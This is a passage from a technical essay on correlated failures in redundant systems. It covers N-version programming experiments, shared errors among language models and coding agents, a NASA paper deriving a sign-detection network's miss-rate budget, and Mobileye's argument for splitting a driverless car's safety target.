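For hardware, analysts estimate beta from failure records of similar equipment or from checklists that score how well the channels are separated. Values of a few percent are common. Checklists about cable routes and maintenance crews are little help with two programs, so researchers have had to run the programs and count how often they fail together.

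### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A second copy of a program fails on the same inputs as the first because software errors are systematic, so a backup has to be a different program. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer.

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson (1986), *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers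 then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program, counting any discrepancy as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to a recalculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at 99% confidence.

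Some pairs failed together far more often than others. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed on every one of those 323 inputs. The Irvine program was right on 99.9% of all inputs, but as a backup it would have prevented none of the Virginia program's failures. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as a Virginia program. So no single value of beta fits every pair, even when all the programs are written to the same specification.

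Several of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs.

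Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had tested only one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines. They concluded only that a redundant system may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that redundancy is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

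### Why separate teams fail together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985, which Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies to AI systems that write and check software. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input $x$. Teams that work separately fail independently on any given input, so two of them both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

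$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would equal the squared average. The actual probability is the squared average plus the variance, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two teams write programs for the same task without seeing each other's work. Suppose also that 1 input in 100 is hard, and that each program independently fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000, and both fail on 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the product of their failure rates.

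Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller replied in 1989 that the teams need not use the same method. If methods A and B find different inputs hard, each has its own difficulty function, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then fails together less often than independent programs would. A camera and a radar might come close to this, since fog obscures a camera's view but hardly affects a radar. The formula proves that deliberate diversity can beat independence, but a designer can't use it to tell in advance which methods will have negative covariance.

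Ghanem therefore proposes measuring each pair by dividing its observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected under independence. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. For the Virginia program and its worthless backup, the ratio is about 1,070.

### Programs written by coding agents

AI models from different companies can make the same programming mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common fault was again geometrical. Many agents used the circle that passes through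 three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from several companies' agents, in all three languages, had this fault.

Majority voting still reduced failures. The 17,296 possible groups of three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. But more than half of that 387 came from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which two good programs could always outvote. Sixty-eight percent of the groups never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, close to the worst group's 419, which suggests that whenever two of the three programs had the same fault, the group failed on almost every input that triggered it.

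Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. That claim is reasonable if the aim is better average reliability. For a risk budget, the nearly constant 416 matters more, because voting does not reduce that part of the risk.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. Majority votes of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary inputs. This is a bad sign for safety, since a system needs its backup most on unusual inputs. The percentages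 may not carry over to current systems, because the study used older or smaller models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, and excluded very easy and very hard problems.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

Some systems compare two outputs instead of voting. The Airbus A310's flap controls, as Knight and Leveson describe them, run two programs and disconnect if the outputs stay too far apart. The crew then use a backup procedure. The comparison doesn't catch cases where both programs make the same mistake, so the system keeps running on the wrong output.

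Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistake. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong, because good models agree on many right answers anyway. On the larger leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. On the smaller one, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

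Part of this agreement comes from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, two people answering independently will often choose it too. The reason for the agreement makes no difference to a risk budget, since the error gets through either way. But the 60% is the chance that the models' answers match once both are wrong, which is not a beta. A beta also depends on the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is. If that chance were 50%, the check would miss 30% of the first model's errors.

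Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether better models make more similar mistakes. Accurate models agree often by chance, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. The researchers corrected for this with the measure

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

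Here $c_{obs}$ is how often the two models agree, weighted by the probability each gives to each option, and $c_{exp}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. The measure is 0 for independent models and can't exceed 1. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in its band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The cause of this trend is unclear, and harder questions seem to explain little of it.

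A pair of models can become safer as the models improve, even if they share a larger fraction of their errors. Suppose that today's models err on 10% of questions and that a second model shares 30% of the first one's errors, so both err on 3% of questions. If later models err on only 2% of questions but share 60% of their errors, both err on 1.2%. Adding the second model now cuts the error rate by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.3. A designer who still assumed a factor of 3.3 would claim an error rate of 0.6%, half the true rate.

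Choosing models that differ more can reduce the overlap. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied all 703 possible pairs of 38 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6. They estimated how differently two models write by compressing their texts together, since texts that share more patterns compress into a smaller file. They then counted matching wrong answers on ten benchmarks, correcting for how likely other models were to choose each wrong option. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the most different, which is still above chance. Choosing pairs by how much their answers differed in meaning made almost no difference to shared failure.

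Adding more models to a vote may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5% right. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which one. If fifteen models were each right on 80% of questions and erred independently, a majority vote would be right on 99.6%.

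### Thirty models worth fewer than two

Researchers can calculate the value of additional models more exactly when the answers are numerical estimates, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, had 15 downloadable models answer 529 questions that call for rough estimates of a quantity. They collected 2.5 million answers and split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question, which averaging does not remove, and a part specific to that answer, which it does.

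For the typical model, the common part made up 91% of the variation in error across questions. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two answers across questions, a group of $N$ answers is as accurate as this number of independent ones:

$$N_{eff} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty of them are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty are equivalent to 1.65. At a correlation of $\rho$, any number of answers is equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent ones, much as a backup's benefit in the beta-factor model can't exceed about $1/\beta$. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by 1.7% in the typical case, whereas independent answers with no common error would have reduced it by at least 74%.

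These results fit Eckhardt and Lee's account closely. On any one question, the errors of separate answers were practically uncorrelated once the common part was removed, and the dependence appeared only across questions. A designer who tested for independence by asking one question many times would find it, and would wrongly conclude that the answers also fail independently across questions.

When models debated by reading one another's answers and revising their own over three rounds, the spread of answers within a group shrank by 93%, but their common error barely changed. Agreement after a debate is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

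The figure of 1.65 applies to the average squared error of fairly small models on questions they found hard. It is not a failure probability, so a designer can't put it into a fault tree.

### How much credit a budget can give

Without measurements of dependence, a designer can rely on only one bound. Two parts can't both fail more often than the better one fails:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le \min\big(P(A),\, P(B)\big)$$

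Like the union bound, this bound holds however the failures depend on each other, but it guarantees only that the pair is as reliable as its better part. A stronger guarantee requires evidence about $P(B \mid A)$, the chance that the second part fails when the first has failed.

This evidence takes a lot of testing to collect. To show with 95% confidence that a pair fails together on at most 5 in 100,000 missions, a team needs about 60,000 missions without a joint failure. If two modules each fail on 1 in 1,000 missions, independence would give a joint failure rate of 1 in a million, and showing that rate takes about 3 million missions without a joint failure. Showing that a single module meets the same targets would take just as many missions, so redundancy saves no testing unless the team assumes something about the dependence between failures. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research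 Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliabilities life-critical software needs.

A company with a system already in service can save some of this work by recording the first module's failures and running the second module on them. If the second module handles 60 of these cases without failing, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 5% of the cases where the first module fails. The 60 cases must be a fair sample of the first module's failures across the operational domain, so failures recorded only in dry weather can't support a claim about fog.

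The failures counted must also be of the kind that the budget limits. Ghanem notes that a model that writes code and a model that checks it could be independent for memory faults but correlated for access-control mistakes. He therefore recommends a separate ratio for each class of fault. For the same reason, results on exam questions can give a designer reason to doubt that two models are independent, but they can't be used to set beta for a driving system.

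Ghanem would repeat the measurement whenever either part gets a new model, a new vendor or further training. Testing each part separately after an update can miss an increase in shared failures. Suppose that two modules each fail on 1 mission in 1,000 and share 5% of their failures, so that both fail on 5 missions in 100,000. Their suppliers then rebuild both on the same new base model. Each module now fails on only 1 mission in 2,000, but they share half of their failures, so both fail on 25 missions in 100,000, five times as often as before.

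## A neural network that reads airport signs: from a hazard target to a miss rate

A single neural network can also provide redundancy by processing several images of the same object. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses this redundancy to convert an aviation limit on a hazard into a limit on how often a network may misread one image. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, believes the paper is the first to connect the two systematically. Its example is an emergency braking system that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. Pai adapts the design assessed in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) and keeps most of that paper's numbers.

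### From the hazard to one sign

A forward-facing camera sends video to the network, which decides whether each image contains a No Entry sign. A simple program then counts the detections in twelve consecutive images and confirms the sign if there are enough. Once the sign is confirmed, the braking controller warns the crew that they are close to an area they must not enter. The full design can also apply the brakes, but Pai covers only the warning.

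Pilots are the main protection, because they watch for the signs and slow down on their own. A missing alert matters only when they are distracted, so Dmitriev and colleagues class it as a minor hazard, which is allowed to occur once in 1,000 flight hours. As with MCAS, this classification and every number derived from it depend on an assumption about what pilots will do.

The next step is a fault tree, in which the limit for the learned component is failing to detect a sign on 4 flights in 10,000. Dmitriev and colleagues assume four-hour flights, so the hourly limit comes to 4 in 1,000 per flight, and the learned component's share is a tenth of that. Counting all four hours may be lenient, since signs matter only during the few minutes of taxiing. If the FAA's restriction on averaging over a long flight applied here, the limit would be 1 in 1,000 per flight, and the component's 4 in 10,000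 would be two fifths of it.

An average flight passes two No Entry signs, so the component may miss each sign at most 2 times in 10,000. Pai writes this halved figure as a limit per flight or per taxi operation, but the halving makes sense only if the limit is per sign.

| Level | Failure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Missing or false alert | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Learned component | Missed sign | 4 in 10,000 flights |
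| Learned component | Missed sign, with two signs per flight | 2 in 10,000 signs |
| Network | Missed detection in one image | 1 in 10 images |

Pai changes the fault tree in two ways. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, but an alert can also be missing when everything is working, because the network didn't recognise the sign. Pai therefore moves missed signs to the branch for malfunctions. Pai also deliberately breaks with convention by giving the network's missed signs a probability, as if they were hardware failures, so the network has a numerical budget. Pai leaves out bugs in the controller's hand-written software, which acts on the network's output and has only a level of rigour instead of a numerical budget.

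### From one sign to one image

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system must be able to recognise a sign from 85 metres away. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react covers 46 metres in that time and needs another 20 metres to stop at the maximum braking rate. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for the network to examine its twelve images.

The program confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. The component therefore misses the sign when the network misses it in seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

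$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

The term $\binom{12}{i}$ counts the ways to choose which $i$ of the twelve images the network gets wrong. If the network gets one image in ten wrong ($p = 0.1$), the sum is about 5 in 100,000, so on paper the system misses about one sign in 20,000. That is a quarter of the budget for one sign. The sum reaches the full budget at a miss rate of about 12.4% per image, and Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

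The tolerable miss rate depends on how many detections the program requires. The formula allows a miss rate of about 17% if five are enough, but only about 8% if seven are necessary. (Pai reads slightly higher values, 17.7% and 8.7%, off a graph.) Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and allowed a miss rate of 19%, using a Poisson distribution, a common approximation for counts of rare events. Pai considers their justification weak. A program with their settings would miss about 4 signs in 10,000 by the binomial formula, which is twice the budget.

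Most of the safety in this calculation comes from multiplying at least seven small probabilities together. Suppose regulators decided that a missing alert was a major hazard. The permitted probability would fall by a factor of 100, to 2 missed signs in a million, but the tolerable miss rate per image would only halve, from 12.4% to about 6.2%. Halving the network's miss rate makes a missed sign a hundred times less likely only if the misses on different images are independent.

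### Twelve images of the same sign

Pai concedes that the misses are not independent. The images show the same sign from nearly the same position, about a tenth of a second apart, and the network gives similar answers to similar images. If the low sun washes out the sign in the third image, it probably does so in the fourth too. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for hard inputs, and here it comes from signs that are hard to read.

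Pai does not work out how much this matters, so the calculations below are not from the paper, though they use its numbers. In every row the network misses exactly 10% of images on average, so it meets the per-image requirement.

| How the misses are spread | Signs missed | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Independently over all images | 5 in 100,000 | One quarter |
| 1% of signs have a 60% miss rate | 6.7 in 1,000 | 33 times |
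| All twelve images fail together | 1 in 10 | 500 times |
| In runs of exactly seven misses | 1.7 in 10 | 857 times |

In the second row, 1% of signs appear in conditions, perhaps snow or glare, that make the network miss 60% of images. It misses about 9.5% of images of the remaining signs, which keeps the average at 10%. Even if the images of each sign are otherwise independent, the component misses about two thirds of the difficult signs. The remaining signs add only about 4 misses per 100,000 signs, so the difficult ones account for nearly all the missed signs.

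If all twelve images of a sign succeed or fail together, eleven of them add nothing and the component misses one sign in ten. The miss rate in the last row is higher because the missed images come in groups of exactly seven, the fewest that lose a sign. The network misses 1.2 images per sign on average, so at most 1.2/7 of signs, or 17%, can be lost, however the misses depend on one another.

By the same reasoning, keeping missed signs below 2 in 10,000 however the misses cluster would require the network to miss no more than about 1 image in 8,600. Real images are unlikely to follow the worst pattern, so this is far stricter than necessary. But the gap between 1 in 8,600 and 1 in 10 shows how much Pai's result depends on an assumption that Pai agrees is false.

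### Specifying a requirement and verifying it

The first of Pai's two replies is that the binomial model only specifies what the component must achieve, and engineers are not allowed to use it to verify the result. They have to test the finished component against each of the paper's ten requirements, using real sequences in which the images depend on one another.

This reply works if they test all ten requirements, because the first is the budget itself, which requires the component to miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. If a team records 15,000 approaches to signs under conditions representative of actual use, and the component confirms the sign every time, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the component meets the budget. The claim assumes nothing about how errors cluster within an approach. For a minor hazard, this test takes a lot of taxiing but is feasible.

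If the team does this, though, the per-image miss rate is not part of the evidence that the aircraft is safe. It remains useful to the developers, who can use it to discard a network that misses 30% of images without first recording thousands of approaches. But they can't conclude that the sign-level budget is safe by testing the per-image rate alone. Doing so is tempting because two of Pai's requirements are a false negative rate of at most 0.1 and a recall of at least 0.9, which are equivalent, and machine learning teams routinely report both measures.

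One of the ten requirements covers a whole run of images, but it does not fill the gap. Pai adds one standard deviation to the average number of misses and divides by twelve, which gives a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187. As a limit on every run, this would allow at most two misses in twelve and so prevent clusters of seven, but a network with independent misses at the permitted 10% would exceed it on about 11% of signs. As a limit on the average run, it would be weaker than the 10% requirement.

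Pai also defends deriving the requirements from random behaviour. A network's behaviour is systematic, so at best the component handles every sequence correctly and at worst it handles every one wrongly. Pai argues that random behaviour lies between these extremes, and that a network meeting these requirements will therefore meet the budget too.

The table above contradicts this. A network that always gets all twelve images right or all twelve wrong can meet the 10% requirement and still exceed the budget by a factor of 500. Its behaviour, like random behaviour, lies between perfect and hopeless, yet it is far less safe than a random network with the same miss rate. The argument holds only if independence is the most dangerous way to distribute a given number of misses. Independence is close to the safest way when failure requires seven misses out of twelve and the average miss rate is only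 10%.

Better requirements would limit the miss rate separately for each viewing condition, much as Levy and Perl set budgets for glare and scratched lenses. These limits would catch the 1% of signs with a 60% miss rate, but only if the requirements listed the condition responsible.

### Failure probability as generalization error

Pai's more lasting contribution may be the link to machine learning theory. Because a fixed network's errors are systematic, its failure probability depends on how often each image occurs. Let $\Pr(x)$ be the probability of meeting image $x$ in use, and let $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ be 1 if network $f$ gets that image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

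$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Machine learning researchers use a similar quantity, the generalization error, which is a network's expected loss on new inputs. The loss measures how bad an answer is. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the expected loss is exactly the sum above. Pai states this as a theorem, which follows almost directly from the two definitions. It lets a safety engineer compare a number from a fault tree with one that a machine learning team already knows how to estimate.

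The team can't measure the generalization error directly, because nobody has every image that the aircraft will ever meet. It measures the error on a test set and asks how far the true value might be from that. Pai requires a true miss rate of at most 12.4%, where the budget runs out, and a measured rate of at most 10%. Pai then uses half the gap between them, 1.2 percentage points, as the tolerance $\epsilon$. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of test images $\eta$ needed for the measured rate to be within $\epsilon$ of the true one, except with probability $\delta$:

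$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.012^2}\ln\frac{2}{0.001} \approx 26{,}393$$

If the network misses 10% of these images, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%. If the images are independent, the component would then miss about 1 sign in 10,000, which is half the budget.

Pai sets $\delta$ to 1 in 1,000 to match the order of magnitude of the hazard limit. But the hazard limit concerns how often the crew lacks an alert, while $\delta$ concerns how often an unlucky test set would mislead the team, so a sensible value for one doesn't determine a sensible value for the other.

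The formula also assumes that the samples are independent. Twelve images from one approach are far from independent, so 26,393 images from about 2,200 approaches might provide little more information than 2,200 independent images. A team could safely meet this condition by taking one image from each of 26,393 approaches.

Pai notes that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic and that other methods need fewer samples. For a miss rate near 10%, the usual normal approximation requires about 6,800 samples. Testing the sign-level budget directly at 99.9% confidence would take about 34,500 approaches without a missed sign. The per-image test therefore needs about a fifth as many samples, but it establishes only the average miss rate, which is the same in every row of the table.

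Both tests depend on $\Pr(x)$, the mix of images in use. Pai accepts that the miss rate may change if the inputs drift, and suggests describing the operational domain carefully and limiting the claim to a period in which the inputs should stay stable. More severe hazards also require much more testing because their budgets are smaller. With a budget a hundred times smaller, the sign-level test would take about 1.5 million approaches at 95% confidence.

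### False alarms and other omissions

Pai considers only cases in which a No Entry sign is present. In the fault tree, however, the component's share covers both missed signs and false alarms. Pai assigns the entire share to missed signs and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

Including false alarms would also change the choice of threshold. Requiring fewer detections makes missed signs rarer but lets a few mistaken detections trigger an alert. A designer who considered only missed signs would conclude that one detection out of twelve is enough. Pai suggests extending the binomial model to a multinomial one, which can cover several kinds of error at once.

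The omission would matter more if the system applied the brakes itself. A false alert distracts the crew briefly, but a false braking command could stop an aircraft on a runway it should be leaving. That hazard might well belong in a higher severity class, which would have a smaller risk budget to divide.

Several assumptions also remove other sources of error:

- The scene contains no other signs or objects that the network could mistake for a No Entry sign.
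- The camera works, is calibrated and stays firmly mounted.
- The images reach the network uncorrupted and in the right order.
- The processing that prepares the images adds nothing misleading to them.

Some of these failures belong elsewhere in the fault tree and have their own shares of the risk budget. A loose camera, for instance, is a mechanical fault, but it also changes the images the network receives, so its effect depends on how well the network performs on crooked images. Pai leaves this property, called robustness, for later work.

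Pai proposes dividing the network's total permitted error into a part for abnormal inputs, such as blurred or distorted images, and a part for ordinary images that the network hasn't seen before. If each error counts towards exactly one part, the two parts add up to the total by definition. The 12.4% might be divided into 4% for abnormal inputs and 8.4% for ordinary ones. Again, the difficulty is establishing how often abnormal inputs occur.

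### Where the rules stand

Pai wrote the paper because existing guidance did not explain how to derive a network's performance limits from a safety target. The main guidance was Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them, provided their networks are frozen before approval. It keeps the existing principles of safety assessment and adds guidance specific to AI.

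In June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 3 of its guidance and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation with little or no human involvement. EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September 2026, the agency was still working toward requirements for individual areas of aviation.

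In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) lists questions for regulators to ask applicants seeking approval for an AI system. One is how the evidence about the system's performance connects to the safety assessment. Pai tries to answer this question, which the conference paper leaves to the applicant.

Industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, through a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body. Members of the committee discussed Pai's work, and parts of it informed the draft. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also applies only up to Level C, the level of rigour for major hazards, so nobody could use it for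 a component whose failure might be hazardous or catastrophic.

The committee's presentation treats a network's errors in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It describes a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But it also equates safety in machine learning with performing at agreed thresholds and accepting some errors. Pai's sign detector fits only the second description, since it meets its requirements while misreading one image in ten.

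The first ballot on the draft, in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples of how to apply it are due in June 2027.

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues had earlier shown how a single sign-reading network could comply with Level D. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), they added a second, dissimilar network to reach Level C. Such a design needs evidence about two kinds of dependence: how often both networks misread the same image, and how often their mistakes persist from one image to the next. If the networks share a camera, glare could make both misread a sign over several images in a row.

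## Driverless cars: splitting the target or testing the whole

Car makers, like the designers of the sign classifier, use dissimilar redundant parts to reach a safety level that one part could not reach alone. A driverless car depends more on this redundancy because its learned perception works at traffic speed with no pilot watching. Its developer can gather evidence that the car meets a safety target by dividing the target among subsystems and testing each one, or by driving the whole car and counting crashes. Since 2017, Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, has argued for dividing the target. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes crash statistics for the whole vehicle.

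### Integrity levels and the rule for splitting them

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment in continuous use, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 requires fewer than one in 100 million hours. The scale stops at one in a billion hours, the strongest claim the standard allows for a single system.

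Its counterpart for road vehicles, ISO 26262, has levels A to D. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could avoid that harm. Level D applies when all three ratings are at their worst, and each one-step improvement in a rating lowers the level by one. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. A driverless car has no driver to avoid the harm, so the third rating can't lower its level.

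For hardware, level D sets a target of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. For software, the levels prescribe how carefully to develop and test it, much as in aviation.

Engineers may split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, either both at level B or one at C and the other at A. If A counts as 1 and D as 4, the levels in each permitted split add up to the original. Adding levels would be the same as multiplying failure probabilities if each level stood for a factor of ten. Each element must be able to meet the safety requirement alone, and engineers must analyse what could make both fail. The hardware target for the whole function stays at level D, so the split relaxes only the rigour of development.

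Under IEC 61508, two independent elements developed to the same level can support a claim at most one level higher, whereas two level B elements in a car support a claim two levels higher. Neither rule is based on measurements of how often such pairs fail together.

These levels also leave out a large part of the risk from learned perception. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that ISO 26262 deals with broken hardware and software bugs, but a car with neither can still make a dangerous decision. A network that runs as built but misses a pedestrian has not failed as the standard defines failure. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings but sets no numerical target for them.

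### Mobileye's case for testing the parts

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, all at Mobileye, start from a human rate of about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which gives a target of one per billion hours. The target covers only accidents that are the driverless car's fault.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" allocates none of the acceptable failure probability to planning. The car follows a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which define safe distances and the proper response when another road user comes too close. The paper proves that a car obeying these rules never causes an accident, as long as others stay within stated limits, such as a maximum braking force. The remaining risk comes from broken equipment, software bugs and sensing errors.

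A sensing error can be a miss, where the system treats a dangerous situation as safe, or a ghost, where it sees a danger that isn't there and may brake hard in front of another car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sensing subsystems based on different technologies, with a majority vote. They do not require full independence, only that for any two subsystems

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le c\,P(\text{one fails})\,P(\text{the other fails})$$

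where $c$ is 1 for independent failures and larger if failures cluster. The vote goes wrong only if at least two subsystems fail. There are three possible pairs, so if each subsystem misses with probability at most $p$, the union bound limits misses by the whole to $3cp^2$. The same limit applies to ghosts, and the total is at most $6cp^2$.

If $c$ is 1, the total stays below one in a billion hours when each subsystem has at most one miss and one ghost in about 77,000 hours. The developer can then test each subsystem on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving, instead of testing the whole system on a billion. The table shows how the requirement changes with $c$, and its last column gives the failure-free hours needed to support each limit at 95% confidence.

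| Value of $c$ | Limit for each subsystem | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 77,000 hours | 230,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 245,000 hours | 730,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 775,000 hours | 2.3 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2.4 million hours | 7.3 million |

The method tolerates dependence fairly well, since a hundredfold increase in $c$ makes the test only ten times longer. But the developer has to know $c$, and the paper gives reasons to expect a low value without measuring it. Radar works in bad weather but makes errors around stray metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) both work poorly in fog, but the camera tends to miss objects and the lidar to detect ones that aren't there, so their errors would not coincide.

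That is physically plausible, but it doesn't give a number. If all the misses fell in the rainiest 1% of hours and were otherwise independent, $c$ would be 100. For the worst pair of programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the same ratio was over 1,000.

Measuring $c$ would cancel out the test hours saved by splitting the target, as it would for any redundant pair. If each subsystem fails once in 77,000 hours, engineers would need about 18 billion hours without a joint failure to confirm with 95% confidence that $c$ is no more than 1, far more than a direct test of the original target would take.

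Mobileye still makes this argument, now with two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* reports that the company has built a development car that can drive on either subsystem alone. The company calculates the car's chance of missing a critical object by multiplying the two subsystems' chances, which amounts to setting $c$ to 1. It validates each subsystem separately against a much shorter time between failures than the whole car needs. Its goal for planning is still zero accidents, but for the acceptable frequency of failure it now suggests that regulators start from rough parity with human drivers, a much weaker demand than the thousandfold improvement of 2017.

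With two subsystems, there is no majority to settle a disagreement. If the car brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, a miss requires both to fail, but a ghost (a false detection) requires only one failure, so the ghost rates add up. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* quotes the company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, who compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison is good for software faults, but two sensing subsystems on one car can also share a power supply, a planner or a team's idea of what a pedestrian looks like, and a fault in any of these can affect both.

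### Tempe: layers that were not there

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car nominally had three layers of protection: Uber's system, Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, and a safety driver. The NTSB's 2019 report explains what happened to each.

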